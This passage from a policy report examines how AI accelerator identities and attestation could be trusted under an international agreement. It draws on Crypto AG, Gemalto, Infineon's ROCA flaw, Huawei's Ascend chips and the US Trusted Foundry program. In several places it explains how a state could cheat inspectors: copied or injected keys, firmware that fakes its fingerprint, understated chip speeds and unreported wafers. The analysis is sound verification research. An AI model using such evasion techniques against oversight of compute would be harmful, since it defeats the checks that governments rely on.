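A foundry in a third country could be secretly controlled in the same way. The host government might be neutral and most of the staff honest, while a few managers worked for one of the parties to the agreement. The GPDel notes that Switzerland's neutral image makes Swiss companies attractive as cover for foreign services. It also concludes that Swiss law allowed the country's own intelligence service to use a Swiss company jointly with a foreign service to spy abroad. States choosing a foundry would therefore have to consider both the host country's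 alliances and what its intelligence service may lawfully do.

The two grades of machine also matter for testing. If an inspector buys a few accelerators on the open market and finds nothing wrong with them, he learns little about the chips that the same foundry made for the inspected state. He would need to take random samples from the delivery itself, and even those may not give a clear answer. In 2020, when Swiss officials considered checking the successor companies' machines before export, the federal government's cybersecurity delegate advised against it because he thought the checks would take a great deal of time and probably give no reliable answer.

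Every check the GPDel learned of found that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities. The GPDel gives much of the credit for this to the state's own codebreakers, who could examine a machine and influence its design. Buying from a Swiss company was not enough without such experts, because a different Swiss company had sold insecure machines to the federal administration, including the intelligence services.

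The GPDel recommended that the federal government buy encryption only from domestic suppliers that let it control the parts of development and production that matter for security. An inspected state could use the same reasoning to insist on chips from its own foundries.

The Crypto AG affair also suggests that victims may keep quiet. Swissinfo, a Swiss public news service, reported that the governments under surveillance hardly reacted in public, because commenting would have meant admitting their own negligence. If a state discovered that its accelerators had a hidden function, it might likewise prefer to replace them quietly or feed the function false information, without warning other buyers of the same chips.

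### Gemalto and the keys on their way to the operators

A SIM card holds a secret key that identifies a subscriber to the phone network. The network sends the card a challenge and computes the correct answer itself, so the design requires the operator to have a copy of the key. The card's maker therefore creates the key, injects it into the card and sends the copy to the operator.

On 19 February 2015, the American news website The Intercept published an article based on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The next day, Gemalto's *Information regarding a publication mentioning a hacking of SIM card encryption keys* (2015) summarized the allegation that, in 2010 and 2011, a joint unit of the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had hacked the keys in SIM cards from Gemalto and possibly other makers. The unit's alleged aim was to monitor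 mobile communications without the consent of operators or users.

Gemalto (2015) published the findings of its own investigation on 25 February. It had records of two sophisticated attacks in 2010. In June, somebody tried to spy on the office network at one of its French sites. In July, somebody sent a customer fake Gemalto emails with an attachment that could download malicious code. Gemalto also detected several attempts to get into the computers of employees who dealt with customers. It could not identify the attackers at the time, but in 2015 it concluded that an NSA and GCHQ operation had "probably happened".

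Gemalto denied that the operation could have led to a massive theft of its keys. It said the attackers had reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys, and that it had found no breach of the separate networks that did. According to Gemalto, the agencies tried to intercept keys as suppliers and operators exchanged them. The company said it had widely introduced a secure transfer system before 2010, and that only rare exceptions could have exposed its own customers.

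The company also found that it had never sold SIM cards to four of the twelve operators listed in the leaked documents, including the Somali operator from which the agencies had reportedly taken 300,000 keys. The documents located Gemalto factories in Japan, Colombia and Italy, where the company had none at the time. They attributed only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges, about 2 percent, to SIM suppliers.

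The scale of the theft and the depth of the intrusion remain in dispute. Gemalto investigated itself, within six days of the article, using records more than four years old. Its failure to find any trace of an intruder is weak evidence, because the agencies had, as the company acknowledged, far more resources than ordinary hackers. However, according to the leaked documents, interception had produced no results against Pakistani networks, and Gemalto confirmed that its exchanges with Pakistani operators used the secure system. This supports its claim that encrypting the keys in transit had worked.

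Gemalto's statement that stolen keys would threaten only second-generation (2G) networks is less convincing. Newer phones also derive their encryption keys from the secret in the SIM, though an eavesdropper may need one of the operator's secrets as well. Gemalto made a stronger point when it noted that most 2G cards in the countries concerned were prepaid and lasted only three to six months. An AI chip may stay in service for years, and a copy of its key would be useful for just as long.

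An inspector needs only a chip's public key, whereas a phone operator also holds a SIM card's secret key. Intercepted enrollment records therefore would not let a spy imitate a chip that had made its own key. Keys made elsewhere and injected into the chip can be stolen until the outside copies are destroyed. The Gemalto affair is a warning about that period, because the supplier was attacked and nobody has accused it of cooperating with the attackers.

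Under an AI agreement, the thief could be the inspected state, which could use stolen keys just as it would use copies from a dishonest factory. The inspector's side might also want to steal keys, because with a chip's key it could sign a false report that the chip had run forbidden software. Each party would therefore want proof that the other had not broken into the factory, even if both considered the factory honest.

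### Infineon's predictable keys

Infineon's chips created their own keys, which is normally the safer method, but did it badly. This failure did not require a spy or a dishonest employee.

*Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, a case study by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, explains the background. To create a key pair for RSA, a widely used signature and encryption scheme, a chip picks two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and multiplies them to get *N* = *pq*, which is part of the public key. Anyone who can split *N* back into *p* and *q* can work out the secret key, but this is not feasible if the primes are properly chosen. Finding large primes is slow on a smart card's small processor, so manufacturers use shortcuts. Infineon's shortcut produced only primes of a special form.

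A simplified example shows how outsiders could notice this without opening a chip. Suppose a faulty generator picks only primes that end in 1, such as 11, 31, 41 and 61. Every product of two such primes also ends in 1, for example 31 × 41 = 1,271. With properly chosen primes, about a quarter of the products would end in 1, so the chance that ten public keys in a row from the same type of card would all do so is about one in a million.

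Infineon's primes left remainders with a similar pattern when divided by many small numbers, so a single public key was enough to recognize the generator. An international team of researchers had been studying how common hardware generates RSA keys and could collect as many public keys as it liked. Because the special form left fewer possibilities for each prime, the researchers could also guess part of a prime and calculate the rest with a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith had published in the 1990s. They named the flaw ROCA, for Return of the Coppersmith Attack.

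The consequences were most visible in Estonia, where people use their identity cards to sign documents and log in to public services. The researchers informed RIA, the state's information system authority, on 30 August 2017, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis*. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports 800,000 flawed cards. On 3 November, the police authority suspended the certificates of 760,000 of them, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed*. The state had been issuing the affected cards since October 2014, so the flaw went unnoticed there for almost three years. RIA knew of no case of anyone abusing it.

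SC Magazine's *Estonia suspends national 760,000 ID cards found prone to encryption vulnerability* gives the researchers' estimates of the cost of breaking one key as $76 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. Two other cryptographers, Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, calculated that large-scale attacks would cost less. At $40,000 per key, breaking the keys of 5,000 accelerators would cost an inspected state $200 million, which a government with a large AI program could afford. A factory that deliberately planted such a weakness could make it far cheaper for itself to exploit.

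Estonia could repair its cards with a software update, which it released on 25 October. Active updating began on 31 October, and a month later holders and police offices had renewed nearly half of the affected cards. A software update could not replace an identity key stored in an accelerator's fuses. Unless the designers had included a spare key, inspectors would have to choose between replacing the chips and accepting answers they could no longer trust.

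Infineon's chips were certified under the Common Criteria, an international scheme in which a licensed laboratory examines a product and a national authority approves the result. The evaluation missed the flaw, plausibly for several reasons. The random numbers that went into the shortcut could be good, because the flaw arose later, when the chip turned them into primes. Each key worked and had the right length, so it would pass a functional test. Infineon also kept the method confidential, so few cryptographers outside the company and the evaluation could examine it. The pattern became obvious only to people who looked for what many keys had in common.

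The supply chain also made it harder for the warning to reach Estonia. Gemalto made the cards around Infineon's chips. *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, an article in the Estonian newspaper Postimees, reports that a Gemalto representative claimed to have told Estonia about the problem in June 2017. The Estonian agencies replied that the information was very vague and that they learned of the flaw from the researchers in late August. An AI agreement could avoid such disputes by requiring every company in the chain to report suspected key flaws directly to both states.

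### Whether audits would have helped

A natural response to all three cases is to have independent auditors check the supplier, as the mobile industry already does. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, runs a Security Accreditation Scheme for the factories that make SIM cards. Auditors visit each site and compare its practices with a common standard, so that each operator doesn't have to inspect every supplier itself. They check the building's physical security, staff vetting, the creation and storage of keys, the handling of sensitive data, the computer networks, and the tracking of cards through production. The certificate expires after a limited time, and the factory then needs another audit.

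Such visits can reveal an unlocked server room, an employee with too many access rights, or a list of keys that nobody deleted. They also encourage suppliers to encrypt keys in transit, which the Pakistani example suggests can thwart even the NSA and GCHQ. It would be foolish to leave such visits out of an agreement that used a third-country foundry.

But the scheme suits suppliers that want to keep their customers' secrets but may be careless. The supplier applies for the audit, pays for it and knows when the auditors are coming. If a government ordered the factory to keep a second set of keys, the staff involved could store them somewhere the auditors would not look. The attackers in the Gemalto affair also spent much of their effort on office computers, customers and emails, which an audit of the production site does less to protect. Gemalto told its customers that outside organizations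 regularly audited and certified its products, infrastructure and processes, yet it still had to admit that the operation had probably happened.

Audits would have been even less effective against Crypto AG. The factory was building the machines its owners wanted, so an auditor who compared production with the design would have found no discrepancy. Discovering the deception would have required analyzing the cipher itself or tracing the owners through Liechtenstein, and the Swiss authorities tried both without success.

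Written rules also need someone to check that people follow them. Estonia had a second scandal with its identity cards soon after the Infineon flaw. Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional* reports that the secret keys of more than 70,000 cards had been generated outside the chip, apparently because this was faster and avoided long queues. The manufacturer denied wrongdoing. According to id.ee's *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, an official notice about the cards still in use, generating the keys outside the chip violated the security requirements. A researcher at the University of Tartu and experts at Cybernetica helped uncover the practice. A busy test plant could violate a treaty that merely prohibited key injection in the same way.

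In both Estonian cases, independent researchers found flaws that the official checks had missed. An AI agreement could therefore give cryptographers on both sides the full list of public keys whenever a foundry enrolled a new batch, along with a description of how the chips generate them. This would cost little and reveal no secret keys. The cryptographers would have a good chance of catching an honest mistake like Infineon's, but would probably not detect a generator that an intelligence service had designed to look random.

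## Huawei's Ascend accelerators: chips made in the inspected state

A government that distrusts foreign suppliers can have its own companies design and make its AI chips. China is attempting this with Ascend, Huawei's line of AI accelerators. Under an agreement, inspectors of Chinese data centers would depend on keys, certificates and records that Chinese companies had created. Chinese inspectors would have the same problem in the United States, where Nvidia designs accelerators and Intel designs and makes chips. Each government would also have to accept any checks it demanded of others.

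### The H20 dispute and China's limits on foreign chips

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, giving it less computing power than the H100 to comply with American export rules. The US government restricted its sale anyway in April 2025, then lifted the restriction in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to Fortune (2025), the regulator was concerned that somebody could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and it demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

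China's cyberspace regulator cited Chinese laws on network security, data security and personal information (Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). It claimed that American AI experts had revealed mature tracking, location and remote-shutdown technology in Nvidia's chips (TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips*). It also pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*).

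This public case against the H20 was weak. The experts' reported remarks were about Nvidia's technology in general, and lawmakers would have had little reason to demand a function that every exported chip already had. But Nvidia's denial didn't settle the matter either. Crypto AG's customers also had their supplier's assurances, and a company acting under secret orders would have issued the same denial.

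The dispute bears on arms control because some proposals would deliberately build similar functions into chips. Baker and colleagues describe accelerators that slow themselves down unless the inspector regularly sends a signed confirmation that they comply with the agreement. A Chinese official who objected to remote shutdown in an H20 would presumably object to this too, at least in an American company's chip.

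In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing exports of a stronger chip, the H200, case by case. Its conditions included third-party testing in the United States for performance and security, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The testing may reassure Washington, but a government worried about tampering would prefer that its chips not pass through American laboratories before delivery.

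Beijing set its own limits on H200 imports. In August, James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that the first H200s had reached the Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company was thought to have an American allowance of up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said China had largely refused delivery (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

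Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed H200s and related products to China. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced this on 17 November and gave no reason. The Commerce Department's new rule, issued the day before, was also meant to keep Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips remotely in foreign data centers. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that it "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

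Beijing's import limits don't prove that it believes the backdoor allegation, since it also wants Chinese companies to buy domestic processors. But either motive would lead it to negotiate for an agreement that let it keep using its own chips.

### Who makes Ascend chips, and how many

Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026) reports that Huawei designs the Ascend chips and that SMIC makes the 910C model with 7-nanometer technology. Some Ascend chips contain TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo. The companies that package and test the chips attract much less public attention. Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026), an article in Chinese state media, claims only in general terms that China's chip industry covers every step from design to testing. Inspectors would need to know which companies package and test Ascend chips,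 because a chip usually receives its identity at the final test.

They would also need to know how many chips Huawei makes, and the public figures are a poor guide. Hart projects that Ascend will have roughly 60 percent of China's AI chip market by the end of 2026. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, says the company estimates that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that Xu gave no sales figures to support the claim and that nobody has independently verified it.

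Huawei also says that customers have more than 1,000 "super-nodes" based on the 910C, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). A super-node links many chips, so this is a count of systems. The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* gives a more useful number for one customer, reporting that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia. National production statistics are too coarse to show an order of this size. China made 53 billion integrated circuits in July 2026, and DeepSeek's entire order would be about 0.0003 percent of that.

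Outsiders can only estimate SMIC's yield, and a small error would leave room for many hidden chips. If SMIC cut 400,000 dies for a chip that uses one die, and reported a yield of 40 percent when the true figure was 45 percent, it would have 20,000 chips beyond the 160,000 for DeepSeek's order.

Huawei has admitted that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Inc. Russia reports that Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components, but did not give details of its production limits. The shortage makes hiding chips more expensive for China, because every hidden chip is a lost sale. A factory can also blame the shortage when fewer chips reach the market than an inspector expected.

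An inspector could try to estimate the maximum output by counting SMIC's lithography machines, which print the circuits. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, has said that Chinese factories still cannot use the most advanced type and depend on an older one. But counting the machines would not show which chips they print. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million phones and other devices with its Kirin processors since 2023. If the same production lines make Kirin and Ascend chips, a false entry in the order book could disguise a batch of accelerators as phone processors.

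### What Huawei discloses about keys

Huawei's clearest public descriptions of device keys concern Kunpeng, its line of server processors. According to its *Hardware RoT*, Huawei writes a root key and a root public key into fuses in each Kunpeng processor and in the chips that manage its servers. The public key supports secure boot, in which the chip checks a signature on each piece of start-up software before running it. Huawei says only officially released software passes this check.

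Kunpeng can also prove to a remote customer which protected software it is running. According to Huawei's *Remote Attestation of TAs*, it signs the proof with an identity key that only the protected area's operating system can use. The fuses also support a standard way of deriving further keys, much like the one in Nvidia's H100.

An inspector would first ask whether the factory injects the root key or the chip generates it, and Huawei does not specify which in its description. Huawei adds that its boot firmware and several related components have passed Common Criteria evaluations, but Infineon's flawed chips had also passed such evaluations.

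Much less is clear about Ascend. Huawei offers a tool called Ascend Cert, which verifies the signatures on software packages and updates lists of revoked certificates (Huawei's *Overview*). It protects a customer from altered software but does not identify a chip. Huawei also has a white paper with a chapter on securing Ascend computing infrastructure, and Baker and colleagues include the company among those that have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips. Ascend may therefore be able to attest in some form. But it is hard to find a public account of its enrollment comparable to Nvidia's for the H100, covering who creates the key, who signs the certificate and what happens to any copies. China would have to supply such an account before declaring Ascend chips under an agreement.

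### When every company answers to one government

Much research on hardware security assumes that the designer is honest but the foundry might cheat. Baker and colleagues, in their RAND working paper, also consider a dishonest designer. They point out that under an international agreement, a government could direct the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user to deceive the inspector together. For Ascend, those parties would include Huawei, SMIC, the packaging and test companies, and a developer such as DeepSeek. Comparing TSMC's die count with Nvidia's certificate count would be a useful check, but if Huawei and its suppliers were colluding, the same comparison would only show whether they had made their counts match.

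Baker and colleagues propose revoking stolen keys so that a theft does not create a permanent weakness. Revocation requires somebody to learn of the theft, but if Huawei kept a copy of every Ascend key on Beijing's orders, nobody would report it.

The inspector could instead treat all factory keys as stolen, revoke them, and have each chip create a new key during an inspection. The new key would still come from a random number generator that Huawei designed and SMIC built, so he would want to mix in his own secret random number. He could not safely send that number over the data center's network, even encrypted with a factory key, because the inspected state might have that key too. He would have to connect his own device directly to each chip, in a place where nobody could intercept the signal. An unaltered chip would then have a key that neither side could calculate alone, but an altered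 chip could still reveal its key later.

Huawei's control over firmware is a separate problem, because the company could approve a version that produces false reports. A chip normally accepts only updates signed by its designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to transfer this signing authority from the designer to the inspector. China would have good reason to refuse, because a hostile inspector could then block an urgent security fix or approve firmware that spied on Chinese developers.

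A chip that required signatures from both sides would be fairer, but Huawei and SMIC would build the circuit that checks the signatures and could make it accept a third, secret key. If Ascend keeps its root public key in fuses, as Kunpeng does, existing chips could accept new authorities only if Huawei had left spare fuses for them.

The inspector also needs a list of reference values for permitted firmware. If Huawei supplied the list, it could include the fingerprint of a forbidden version. Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides create the reference values together by simulating a compliant start-up.

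This remedy is less vulnerable to collusion than the others, because anyone with the firmware can recalculate its fingerprint. The inspector would still have to study the firmware itself, since a correct fingerprint doesn't show that the code is safe. Baker and colleagues would run the simulation with confidential computing to keep the code private, but they warn that this is secure only on equipment the inspector already has reason to trust, so somebody would have to provide a computer that both states accepted. Even with a perfect list, the chip might report a false fingerprint, because firmware takes part in measuring itself and a malicious version might hide its own changes. Baker and colleagues suggest physically examining the memory that holds the first start-up code.

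False specifications matter if the agreement limits total computing. Inspectors would estimate how much work the declared chips could do and ask the state to account for it. If Huawei claimed that a chip performed 400 trillion operations a second when it could perform 500 trillion, the chip would finish its declared work in 80 percent of the time. Across 100,000 chips, the spare time would equal 20,000 chips running around the clock, even if every chip's identity were valid.

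Baker and colleagues suggest comparing such a chip with known models for a rough check. A speed test gives only a minimum for the chip's performance, because a factory could make a chip run slowly until it received a secret signal. For a precise check, the researchers would scan the layout to work out how many operations the chip can do per clock cycle, and determine the clock speed separately, for example from electromagnetic emissions. A large block of arithmetic circuits would be hard to hide from a scan. The operator could raise the clock speed after the inspectors left, but the chips would then draw more power, which a meter might detect.

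All of this assumes that the inspector knows what the circuits are supposed to do. He would have to check that the finished chip matched Huawei's design and that the design contained no backdoor. An open-source root of trust would let both sides study the most sensitive part, but Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy, a genuine, working circuit that does not control the rest of the chip. To rule this out, Huawei would have to disclose the connections around it. Baker and colleagues think such disclosures might harm companies less than expected, partly because thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs, but this may not persuade Huawei to show its circuits to American inspectors.

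### What China would gain and the inspector would lose

This is the easiest arrangement for China to accept. China would not need to allow foreign observers at SMIC or foreign circuits in its data centers, and the United States could not end the agreement's supply of chips by changing an export rule. Huawei could add whatever certificates the treaty required to its existing production process.

China gives up performance by relying on its own chips. Hart estimates that the 910C runs language models at 60 to 70 percent of the H100's speed, and has only about one-seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's newer B300 in a low-precision format. But China has accepted this loss for reasons unrelated to arms control. According to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), Huawei wants Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model.

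An agreement could not rely on Ascend chips alone, at least for some years. Inc. Russia reports that leading Chinese developers still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips mainly to run the finished models. Some of those Nvidia chips may have been exported illegally. The Indian Express describes research that found numerical patterns in Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on banned Nvidia hardware. Owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to declare them, whatever Beijing wanted.

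Huawei's certificates could be useful against a company that hid Ascend chips from its own government, because the company would not have Huawei's help. Beijing could also use attestations to check whether developers were following the rules. This would give other states some reassurance if they mainly feared that China would fail to control its companies, but very little if they feared that Beijing itself would cheat.

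Better designs would help only with chips Huawei had not yet made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Huawei also cannot fill its existing orders, so making replacements for China's older chips would leave less capacity for those orders. During the changeover, an inspector would have to accept two kinds of Ascend chip, and the inspected state could cheat with the older kind.

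The United States and China could agree to accept each other's domestic chips on the same weak terms. That would be easy to present as fair, and some governments might prefer it to no agreement. Each side would then rely mostly on evidence from outside the chips, such as power measurements, whistleblower reports and its own intelligence.

### Inspectors adding their own identity

Inspectors who distrust Huawei's records could create their own. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until they are destroyed, perhaps with video cameras and unique identifiers that are hard to forge. They suggest that users with only a few chips could be exempt. This plan is useful to an inspector facing a hostile factory because someone else can supply the identifier after the factory has finished.

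The identifier could be a tag on the chip's package that breaks when anyone removes it, such as a patch of clear resin with randomly scattered particles. Inspectors would photograph the particle pattern and check it against that photograph on later visits. The identifier could also be a certificate for a new key that the chip creates in front of the inspectors, or a small separate chip from a supplier that both sides accept. China would probably find the resin easiest to accept, because it contains no electronics that could be used for spying.

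The tag would solve some of the problems with factory identities. SMIC could give two chips the same key but not the same pattern of particles. Once the parties had tagged the existing stock, an untagged AI chip in a large data center would itself be evidence of a violation, even if it shared a declared chip's key.

Inspectors would also handle each chip as they tagged it. They could have it run a calculation on the spot that a cheap computer with a copied key could not finish in time. On later visits, they would need to check only a random sample. If the inspected state had removed 5,000 of 100,000 tagged chips, checking 59 randomly chosen positions would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing.

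The method depends heavily on where the tag is. Accelerators often have a metal lid or cooling plate over the die. If inspectors tagged only the lid, the inspected state could move the lid to a different chip without damaging the tag. The tag would have to cover a joint that nobody could open without damaging the tag, and technicians would still need a way to replace failed parts. Each repair would be a chance to cheat, so an inspector might have to attend.

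Tags also don't help inspectors find chips that the factory never presents, such as good dies that SMIC reported as scrap. Inspectors would need access to the factory or information from outside it to find those.

A tag also reveals nothing about the circuits underneath, which could still falsify reports or run faster than Huawei had claimed. A new key is more useful than resin because it can sign a report, but the same suspect circuits would store the key and prepare the report. The inspector could be confident that the chip was the one he saw last year and still not know what it had been doing since.

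## The US Trusted Foundry program: what it costs one state to trust a factory

Since 2004, the US Defense Department has bought chips for weapons and intelligence systems through its Trusted Foundry program. The factories are on American soil, their owners want the contracts, and the government vets the workers and decides who may handle the chips. Few governments could hope for better conditions, so the program gives some idea of what it takes to trust a chip factory even before a rival state is involved.

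### A single supplier and its sale

The program began because chip production was moving to Asia. In *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, Mak (2015) told Congress on behalf of its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), that foreign suppliers gave adversaries more chances to insert malicious code into chips and steal designs. The National Academies also list sabotage of weapons among the dangers.

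The military had little influence over commercial manufacturers, because it wanted small numbers of unusual chips and sometimes needed them for decades. IBM was the only US-based company that could make the advanced chips the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wanted. The Pentagon and the NSA made it their sole source under a ten-year contract. *DOD, NSA Enter A New World Order*, an article from the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, puts the contract's initial value at more than $600 million.

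In 2005, the Defense Science Board, an advisory panel, urged the Pentagon to plan for its future chip supply before problems with each source became emergencies. The Pentagon began accrediting more companies the following year. By August 2014 it had 64 trusted suppliers, 16 of which could make chips, but only IBM had leading-edge technology. Industry officials told GAO that customers used the others very little.

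That October, IBM announced plans to transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners. The business was so unattractive that IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it, according to Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. The companies completed the transfer in July 2015. The Potomac Institute, a research institute, found that the government had no plan for losing access to these chips, and Mak told Congress that it had no near-term alternative. Unlike Crypto AG's customers, who did not know who owned their supplier, the Pentagon was in this position after a public sale that American regulators had approved.

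### What accreditation requires

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits the suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* defines trust as confidence gained by assessing the people and processes that design, make and distribute critical components. A supplier needs security clearances for its premises and staff. It must maintain an assured chain of custody, so that someone accountable holds the chips at every stage. It must also prevent tampering, protect the chips from reverse engineering and pose no reasonable threat of a supply interruption.

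A company can hold accreditation for just one stage, such as design, packaging or testing. A Pentagon instruction requires buyers to use accredited suppliers for custom chips that have a specific military use in the systems it covers.

Coleman, then chief scientist of the Air Force, led a panel of 27 experts that reviewed the program for Congress. The panel explained that GlobalFoundries added security measures to its commercial production instead of building a separate factory for the government. Independent assessors work beside the company's staff to check that they comply.

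The panel also sketched what such measures could involve. For classified chips, engineers would work on a classified network, cleared staff would oversee the handling of wafers and masks (the stencils for printing circuits), and packaging would take place in a secured area. For sensitive but unclassified chips, the factory would separate the customer's data, restrict access to it and follow a set procedure for scrapped wafers. A treaty would need a strict version of the scrap procedure to prevent false scrap reports.

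All of this relies on the judgment of one government. The Trusted Foundry Program's official supplier list from October 2016 includes DMEA itself among the accredited foundries. A Chinese inspector would surely object to that, even if an American weapons buyer might not.

### The price in money and technology

In September 2023, GlobalFoundries (2023) announced a new ten-year contract with a ceiling of $3.1 billion and a first award of $17.3 million. *GlobalFoundries Secures $3.1B DoD Microelectronics Supply Contract* (Edwards, 2023) reports that the government again chose a single company. The contract can average at most $310 million a year, which covers chips as well as security. At the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume, the full $3.1 billion would buy about 103,000 accelerators, fewer than the number of Ascend chips DeepSeek plans to install at one data center.

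Nobody seems to know what the security alone costs. Coleman's panel found estimates of $200 million to $5 billion for adding classified production to a commercial process and judged them not credible without supporting analysis. States that wanted to adapt a leading-edge foundry for a treaty would have no reliable figure to start from.

The program has also limited its users to older technology. Engineers label each generation of chipmaking in nanometers, and smaller numbers are newer. *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017) reports that the government's one trusted factory for such work offered nothing finer than 32 nanometers in 2017. GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process won accreditation in spring 2023, and that August the Pentagon had no plan to accredit anything finer. SMIC makes Huawei's 910C at 7 nanometers, so the American program's most advanced process was behind the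 one Huawei was using under export controls.

The Pentagon itself usually avoids these costs. Coleman's panel found that the vast majority of chips in American military systems are commercial products from outside the trusted supply chain. The panel knew of no department program that had made chips to reduce risk regardless of cost.

### From vetted people to factory data

Accreditation had another weakness besides old technology. According to Coleman's panel, the program mainly protects secrets and assumes, without verifying, that good commercial practice keeps the chips free of alterations. The panel described the approach as "based on trusting humans" and thought it reasonable to assume, but impossible to prove, that cleared workers had not subverted production.

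The panel also thought the program concentrated on the wrong stages. It rated the risk of alteration as high in design, packaging, testing and configuration, but only medium-low in making the masks and wafers. Enrollment usually happens at the test plant, so an agreement that guarded the wafer line but left the test plant to a contractor would repeat the US program's mistake.

However, the low rating for wafers does not apply equally to every foundry. The panel reasoned that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to alter a chip without being detected. That is plausible when the adversary is a spy inside an honest company, so it is plausible for an honest foundry in a third country. At a foundry in the inspected state, the engineers who would normally notice the alteration might be the people making it.

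The alternative is to check data from the factory. The Pentagon called its version "quantifiable assurance". Modern factories already measure each production step closely to catch defects, and independent analysts can use the same records to look for tampering. If a batch of wafers waited unexpectedly long between two steps, someone may have had time to interfere with it. If the factory treated one customer's batch differently from the rest, it should be able to explain why. And if a customer ordered 1,000 wafers but the records show 1,050 passing through a machine, the factory may have made extra chips.

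A related idea, "zero trust", comes from computer network security. NDIA's *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021), a paper from an American defense industry association, defines it as placing no implicit trust in any one component of a system. Each component must pass repeated checks to be accepted. For chips, this means assuming that an adversary is already somewhere in the supply chain.

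The main attraction for the Pentagon was access to better factories. In its 2018 budget request, the Department of Defense said it wanted other ways of assuring trust so that it could use the most advanced commercial chips. Merritt reported hopes of using several leading-edge factories by 2019, but progress was much slower. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2022) found that the department had missed a legal deadline of January 2021 for setting the security standards. In August 2023, Coleman's panel still considered the method a prototype.

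New military GPS receivers needed a chip that no accredited supplier could make, and the Pentagon at first refused to relax the rule. It agreed to the use of a commercial foundry after the engineers analyzed the threats and proposed safeguards. Getting access to the technology took more than two years. The engineers also kept the military functions out of the design and planned to add them after manufacture, so the foundry would never see them. Flashbots' option of creating a chip's key only after delivery would likewise keep the key from the foundry.

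A later pilot tested the data checks. Two defense contractors, BAE and Raytheon, prepared three chip designs for production at Intel and GlobalFoundries. The factories and design teams delivered the data the government requested, nearly all of which they already collected. The reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the designs. But each company formatted its data differently, and the volume of data made analysis daunting. Sharing proprietary information was a major barrier even though the companies were working for their own government. Some vendors of design software wanted confidentiality agreements before anyone could look at their tools' output.

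Factory data is also limited because the factory itself produces the records, which matters more for a treaty than for the Pentagon. A dishonest foundry could delete the 50 extra wafers from its logs. It would have to do so consistently across hundreds of production steps, which is harder than reporting a false yield, but a government could assign people to do it.

### The case for keeping accreditation

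Supporters of the existing program make some good arguments. NDIA's paper calls zero trust for hardware unproven, with unknown costs and effectiveness, and warns that careless use could create a false sense of security. It points out that a computer network can usually switch to another server when one fails a check, but chip supply chains often lack alternatives, so a customer whose only foundry fails a check may have no chips. The paper recommends developing the new methods alongside accreditation.

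Two of its eleven principal authors worked for GlobalFoundries, which had an interest in preserving the program. But Coleman's panel, which as a body had no such interest, reached much the same conclusion two years later. The panel called the choice between the two approaches a false dichotomy and recommended using both. It also objected to the name "quantifiable assurance", because people can evaluate evidence for assurance but cannot measure assurance as a number.

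Supporters also dispute the program's reputation for guarding only wafer fabrication. A Potomac Institute paper calls "foundry" a misnomer, since the program also covers design, packaging and testing. DMEA's accreditation categories support this, although Coleman's panel described the program as focused on fabrication. But the broader scope does not answer the panel's main criticism, because clearing a test laboratory's staff does not establish whether the chips they tested are unaltered.

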